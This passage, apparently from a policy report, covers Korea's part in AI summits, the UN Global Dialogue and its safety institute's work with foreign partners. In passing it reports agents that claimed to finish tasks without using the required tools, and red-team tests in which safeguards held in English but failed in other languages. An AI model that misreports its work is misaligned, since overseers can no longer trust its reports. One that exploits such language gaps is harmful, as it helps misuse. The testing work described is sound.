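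Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund have endorsed the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published. The countries include South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. A few signatories seem to have joined late, since earlier counts were 88 and 89.

The declaration has seven themes, including access to computing, skills, science and energy efficiency. Under each, the signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary project. The passage on "secure and trusted AI" comes closest to the Seoul agenda. In it, the signatories say it is important to better understand "potential security aspects", endorse voluntary measures led by industry, and welcome a shared collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. The declaration does not mention the Seoul summit or its commitments, and so drops the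 brief acknowledgement made in Paris.

Companies also made new promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Signatories agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. The statistics are meant to help governments study jobs and productivity. Both promises are useful, but neither requires a company to assess whether a model is dangerous or to withhold one that is.

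The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names eleven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and four Indian developers. It names no Korean company, though its list may be incomplete. It would be surprising if Naver had not signed, because its home market is Korean and it should benefit from better testing in languages other than English.

On the last day of the summit, Bae and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the ministerial council of the Global Partnership on AI, which their countries co-lead in 2026. OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), the co-chairs' summary, says the partnership aims for AI that is human-centric, good for growth and "safe, secure and trustworthy". According to DigitalToday (2026), ministers agreed that accountability for AI systems, stable access to computing and better implementation of policy are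 important. Bae urged them to move from discussing AI's potential to using it responsibly and achieving tangible results.

The Korea AI Action Plan, approved five days later, lists the partnership among the forums for forming safety norms. As co-chair, Korea was in a good position to start forming them in New Delhi, but the points the ministers agreed on are too general to count as norms, and only accountability has much to do with safety.

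The National AI Strategy Committee had a small part in this. Its vice chair, Lim Moon-young, attended the World Governments Summit in Dubai earlier that month, where he spoke on Korean democracy and AI and met Emirati ministers and companies. DigitalToday quotes him as saying that the visit declared Korea a country that "leads global norms and values in the AI era". The agreed follow-up covered the committee's five working groups with the Emirates and a joint response to security and ethical problems on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Two weeks later, the science ministry, rather than the committee, led the delegation to the summit where governments were negotiating a common text.

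### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, fulfilling a promise in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society use the forum to discuss cooperation and exchange good practice, but it cannot make rules. The same resolution set up a 40-member independent scientific panel, which reports on the state of the evidence each year.

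The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, including the many that the AI summits had never invited. The programme covered AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights (United Nations, 2026). The scientific panel, chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise the panel's evidence.

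On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed Cha Ji-hoon, Korea's UN ambassador, to co-lead preparations for the second session with Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Korea Herald expects Korea to play a "coordinating role" and links the appointment to Lee's aim of making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

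As co-chairs of the second session, Cha and Williams can influence which topics are scheduled, who speaks and how the organisers sum up the discussion. Before the first session, six months of consultations produced more than 1,500 written submissions, which had to be condensed into a two-day programme. The co-chairs could bring back the question of risk thresholds by giving it time on the programme and inviting the scientific panel to present evidence on it. They also have more influence over a text than their predecessors had, because the General Assembly asked them in Resolution 79/325 to seek common ground among governments on priorities for AI governance, as a contribution to the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact.

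The co-chairs cannot commit any government to anything, and a text that needs broad agreement will move towards what the most reluctant large country accepts. The United States sent only a working-level adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and growth. The co-chairs have no control over the scientific panel's findings, and they share the organising with a secretariat drawn from four parts of the UN system. Cha also has to be seen as fair to all sides, so he has less room to promote Korean positions than an ordinary delegate.

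Tanner and colleagues, who summarised a discussion among policy experts in July 2026, report that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The Korean co-chair may therefore be preparing its last session, unless the General Assembly renews the mandate. The experts expected little of substance from the Assembly without cooperation between the United States and China on specific problems. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies.

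The foreign ministry will do most of this work. The committee's task force has so far not included the UN Dialogue in its reported list of venues for Korean proposals in 2027, even though a Korean will co-chair the Dialogue.

### The dispute over the summits' change of focus

Many people who work on AI safety think the summits lost their purpose after Seoul. TIME wrote during the New Delhi summit that governments originally designed the series to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that delegates in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Some policymakers traced the shift from governance to commerce to the Paris summit, and said that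 New Delhi often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

Others see the change as progress. The Asia Group argues that voluntary frameworks made it easier for countries to help shape norms, and points out that New Delhi attracted far more signatories than Paris. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed a move away from "theoretical hazards" towards spreading AI's benefits. A better argument is that a handful of rich countries cannot write rules for a technology everyone uses and expect the rest to follow them. The consultations before the UN's Geneva session suggest that the rest want help with building AI capacity. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group of participants to put this first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

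This is a good case for adding development to the agenda, but it does not explain why severe risks had to come off it. The ministers' statement in Seoul covered both, and India, Indonesia, Kenya and other countries without frontier developers still signed it. The bigger change between Seoul and Paris was a new US administration, which opposed international rules on AI and said so at every later meeting. A host who wanted an American signature had good reason to leave thresholds out. India got that signature with a text that contained almost nothing a government could object to.

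The loss is also smaller than the declarations alone suggest. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* observed that side events in Paris showed real progress in research on managing AI risks, even as political interest faded at the main event. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called it a good sign that companies made any commitments in New Delhi and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Still, technical work without political backing depends on companies' goodwill and a few institutes' budgets.

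Korea helped to start widening the summits' agenda beyond safety in Seoul, but Yoon kept safety as an equal part of it. Since then, Korean ministers have cited the Seoul summit as a credential while speaking mainly about chips, infrastructure and shared prosperity. In the reported accounts of their speeches in Paris and New Delhi, neither Yoo nor Bae asked what had happened to the thresholds.

### Geneva, 2027

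Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, separately from the UN Dialogue held there in 2026. Switzerland signed the ministers' statement in Seoul and the later declarations in Paris and New Delhi. The companies that signed up in New Delhi are due to publish their statistics on AI use by the 2027 summit. Korea could use the summit to present the cooperation proposals that the committee's task force is preparing.

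## Working with the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan on AI safety

Between summits, Korea AISI handles most of Korea's technical work with other governments on AI safety. It meets its American, British and Japanese counterparts directly and through the International Network, to which all four countries belong. So far the partners have mostly held workshops and compared testing methods, and have published few joint results.

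### Korea AISI

Korea AISI opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as a follow-up to the May summit in Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Kim Myuhng-joo heads the institute. The AI Basic Act provides for it, but it remains part of ETRI, the state electronics research institute, and has limited control over its own hiring and budget. It assesses risks but cannot approve or block products, and companies and ministries decide what to do about the risks it finds.

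Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the ruling party, obtained figures on the institute's capacity from the science ministry in September 2026. The evaluation office has seven staff, one of whom works on law and standards, so six people actually test models. They have five servers with graphics processors, two of them rented from a private cloud. Lee's office considers this too little to test the largest models properly. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, compares the institute with its three partners:

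| Country | Staff | Budget in 2026, won |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 billion |
| United Kingdom | About 200, over 100 of them technical | About 121.6 billion |
| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | About 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31, rising to 60 this year | Over 80 billion, after a supplementary budget |

The staffing gap is somewhat smaller than it appears, because the Korean figure excludes researchers who do not test models. About 30 Korea AISI researchers attended a single workshop in January 2026. The budget gap is harder to dismiss, since UK AISI has nearly 14 times as much money. Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act to make Korea AISI legally independent, with its own budget and the power to hire.

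Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models. In May 2026 it published the models' names and what it had tested them for, but not the results. Its first detailed report followed on 15 June, as 이 (2026) describes in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. For the report, Korea AISI and Singapore's institute tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks often handled data unsafely, and some reported finishing a task although they had not used the tools it required. The report does not name the models. Kim said the institute would publish as much as possible in future unless a company objected.

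### The International Network and its tests

The International Network held its founding meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, a week before Korea AISI opened. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia's industry department (2025) describes the network's work as building on the Seoul Statement of Intent.

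Korea took part in the Network's second and third joint tests. In the second, led by Singapore, nine members tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in ten languages including Korean and Japanese. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. According to the Network's report, the safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. AI graders and human reviewers also sometimes disagreed, so tests that rely on AI graders may be less reliable in some languages than in others.

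The third test examined agents, and its findings appeared in July 2025. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led one on cybersecurity. The participants used both open and closed models, along with existing public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so the exercise produced more evidence about testing methods than about which models are safe.

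### Why the Network dropped "safety" from its name

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, and the United States followed in June. Kim told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that members discussed renaming the Network too when they met in Canada that July, but some opposed it and the proposal failed. The members agreed to keep working together on safety despite their governments' different approaches. They also expected Britain to take over leadership from the United States after November. Korea's science minister had wanted that role for Korea five months earlier.

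The opposition had given way by December, when the members met in San Diego. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Britain had led the calls for the rebranding, and that Kim said it was mainly meant to align the group's priorities with rapid advances in AI.

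Kim's explanation is probably incomplete. AI did advance between July and December, but the new name also suited the two governments that had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, states that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Washington can support a group devoted to measurement more easily than one devoted to safety, and without the United States, the Network would lack the country where most frontier developers are based.

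### The Seoul meeting of July 2026

The Network met in Seoul in July 2026. Its members meet alongside large machine learning conferences, and one was held in Seoul that month, so Korea can take little credit for the location. The meeting coincided with the completion of the Network's first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

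The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It advises them to work in this order:

1. Decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure.
2. Choose benchmarks that measure it, and check that these are neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data.
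3. Fix how they will prompt the model and score its answers, and compare the automated scores with human judgements on a sample.
4. Try to bring out the model's real abilities, since a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak.
5. Run the test, keep records and look for errors.

The guidance recommends scoring every model the same way but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do. This is sensible advice for a small institute or a private testing firm. However, the guidance leaves out most of the methods that would reveal the severe risks ministers described in Seoul in 2024. It does not cover studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or attacks on its safeguards. It also leaves tests of agents largely to other publications, though the members plan to work on those tests next.

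To accompany the meeting, institutes from Singapore, Canada and France each published an article on an open question in testing, but Korea AISI did not.

### The United States

Korea and the United States set up a working group on AI in April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October 2025, they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI and other technologies that includes plans for cooperation between CAISI and Korea AISI.

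South Korea and the United States had begun their main joint work on safety two months before the deal. From 25 to 28 August 2025, Korea AISI joined two American national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, for a workshop in Livermore, California, with support from the State Department. The participants discussed how people could misuse language models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and practised red-teaming, according to Korea AISI's *미국 리버모어에서 열린 CBRN AI 안보 리스크 국제 협력 (8월말)* (2025).

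The State Department convened a second exchange at Korea AISI from 26 to 29 January 2026. Eleven Americans attended from the department, two laboratories and CAISI. The Korean side presented its tests of agents in closed environments and a method for automatically generating test prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). The group also visited Korea's defence research agency.

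These exchanges relate more closely to the dangers that ministers named in Seoul than any of Korea's other work with its three partners. The institute's account describes presentations, case studies and discussion, but no joint test of a model. The State Department was in charge, and CAISI was one of several participants.

#### Agreements with American developers

On 17 June 2026, Korea AISI and OpenAI signed a memorandum to share methods and benchmarks for testing high-risk uses of AI, and to exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, reports that this was OpenAI's fourth such agreement with a national institute, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan. The memorandum resulted from talks between OpenAI and a vice minister of science. 박 also expects it to help Korea apply the AI Basic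 Act's computing threshold, because officials need developers' help to check how much computing a model used.

The science ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic a day later. It provides for red-teaming of AI agents, tests for misuse in Korean and faster sharing of information on cyber threats. The ministry had signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind in April, and the institute is using it as a basis for talks on safety frameworks and testing methods.

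None of the reported terms guarantees the institute access to a model before its release. Five months later, in November, Kim told ZDNet Korea that companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to test something. He said Korea would therefore still have to secure access through diplomacy and regulation while improving its own skills.

#### The export control on Mythos 5

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could also restrict other countries' access to leading models, when it placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5. At his first press conference as the committee's vice chair, on 31 August, Ha Jung-woo argued that such controls could return at any time and that unequal access could leave some countries less capable than others. He said Korea therefore had to remain able to build frontier models itself, as Nam (2026) reports in *New AI policy chief warns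 of export control risks*.

This is a reasonable argument for insurance, because a country that relies on foreign models for public services or cyber defence is vulnerable if another government can cut them off. But the value of that insurance depends on the quality of the Korean models, and Ha acknowledged doubts about the state's programme to develop them. He wanted to review whether the programme was still viable and how it could narrow the gap with the leaders.

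Korean models would only partly help with safety testing. Evaluators would gain experience and could examine a powerful system without needing a foreign company's permission. They would still need access to American models, because Koreans will keep using those whatever Korea builds. A memorandum with a developer cannot secure that access if the US government restricts the model.

#### Between Washington and Beijing

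Closer cooperation with the United States also raises the question of how far Korea can work with China. At a Korea Times discussion in October, former national security adviser Kim Sung-han suggested agreeing on limits with the White House first, then cooperating with China on consumer AI but not on the most advanced or military systems. The opposition lawmaker Lee Jun-seok warned against shutting China out, partly because Chinese models are much cheaper to run. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, saw opportunities for Korean memory chips in American efforts to exclude Chinese suppliers, but also a risk of Chinese retaliation (Nam, 2026, *Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI*).

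Kim Myuhng-joo thinks Korea could test American and Chinese AI models if the two countries ever agreed to limits on AI, since neither would readily let the other inspect its best models. He has said that Korea would volunteer as the third-country tester, though he called the idea a hope for now (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*).

The idea has two weaknesses. Korea AISI has six people to do the testing, and China would have to trust an institute that discusses weapons risks with the US State Department and US national laboratories. Singapore, with its own institute and good relations with both powers, could make a similar offer. Korea might have a better chance as one member of an international team.

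### The United Kingdom

Korea's technical work with Britain goes mainly through the International Network, which Britain now coordinates. In August 2026, Kim told the British that Korea would actively join an international evaluation system if the national institutes ran it together. The two sides have yet to turn this offer into a joint programme.

On 15 May 2026, the British Embassy in Seoul hosted a discussion of that year's International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. UK AISI organised it with the Korea Development Institute, a state economic think tank, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). The event usefully brought the evidence on frontier AI to Korean policy experts, but it only presented finished research.

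Developers give UK AISI new models before release, access that Korea lacks. The institute tests whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and whether users can bypass their safeguards. It recently examined Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In May 2026, Microsoft signed separate agreements with UK AISI and CAISI on testing its frontier models, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까*.

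Britain did not have this access from the start, despite the developers' promises at Bletchley. It hired a large technical staff and secured priority access to £1.5 billion worth of national computing resources, which gave companies a reason to want its opinion. Korea could do the same, but probably not on its present budget.

### Japan

Cooperation with Japan started late and has moved quickly. After a summit in September 2025, the two governments revived a joint science committee that had not met for 16 years. This led to the first meeting of the foreign ministries' AI officials, in Tokyo on 5 February 2026. They discussed national policies, physical AI and their positions in forums such as the UN, the G7 and APEC, and agreed to meet regularly, according to *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

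Officials from science and industry ministries and the National AI Strategy Committee joined diplomats at the second Japan–South Korea meeting on AI, held in Seoul on 21 October. The agenda included frontier AI and the security of AI systems. *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席* (春夏冬, 2026) notes that the Japanese foreign ministry announced no joint project or statement. The committee therefore attended a meeting on AI safety with a partner government, but there is no public record of what its officials contributed.

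The Korean and Japanese AI safety institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 researchers and engineers. On the first day, the Korean institute presented its policy research and model tests, and the Japanese institute described trials in health care and robotics. On the second day, the Japanese institute explained JAI-Trust, a project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan, and the two discussed how to test models across languages and cultures. In the session on AI security, the Korean institute presented its red-teaming of models that handle images or sound as well as text, and the two institutes compared their work and current problems.

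The Japanese institute's notice calls the workshop a valuable chance to develop a shared view of the problems, as summarised in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026). The notice mentions no signed agreement or plan for joint work. The workshop could still lead to the joint research that the Korea AI Action Plan calls for, because both institutes are building tests for languages that American developers are likely to cover less well than English.

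### What Korean-language testing can add

Critics such as Lee Jeong-heon are right that Korea AISI is too small for the role Korean officials would like it to play. More money would pay for evaluators and servers, which are increasingly needed because tests of agents take longer and must be repeated many times. Kim has asked the government for an isolated facility where Korean companies could test models without endangering other systems. He also wants specialist firms to do some of the testing, since the institute cannot do every kind itself. These measures would not oblige foreign developers to give the institute their unreleased models.

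Supporters of the institute can argue that it is better placed than UK AISI to test models in Korean. Kim says that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, so foreign scores are a poor guide to how safe it is for Korean users. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists testing across languages and cultures among the areas of consensus for the Network's members, because safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic both cover tests in Korean, which suggests that developers also see some value in them.

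Such tests also bear on severe risks, because if a model refuses to help with a biological weapon in English but complies in Korean, anyone with a translation tool can use the gap. Korea AISI can look for such failures in models already on the market, at modest cost and without special access, but by then the public is already exposed. Before anyone can check whether a safeguard holds in Korean, someone also has to establish whether the model has the dangerous ability, which usually takes experts and computing power that Britain has and Korea lacks.

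Singapore has shown that this approach can work well for a small country. It led the Network's multilingual test and half of its test on agents, while Korea took part in both. Korea AISI has its own Korean benchmark data and a list of 42 tested models, but other institutes cannot learn much from the list without the results. Kim wants foreign governments to recognise Korean evaluations so that companies do not have to repeat them abroad. To gain that recognition, the institute will have to publish its methods and scores, as it began to do with Singapore in June.
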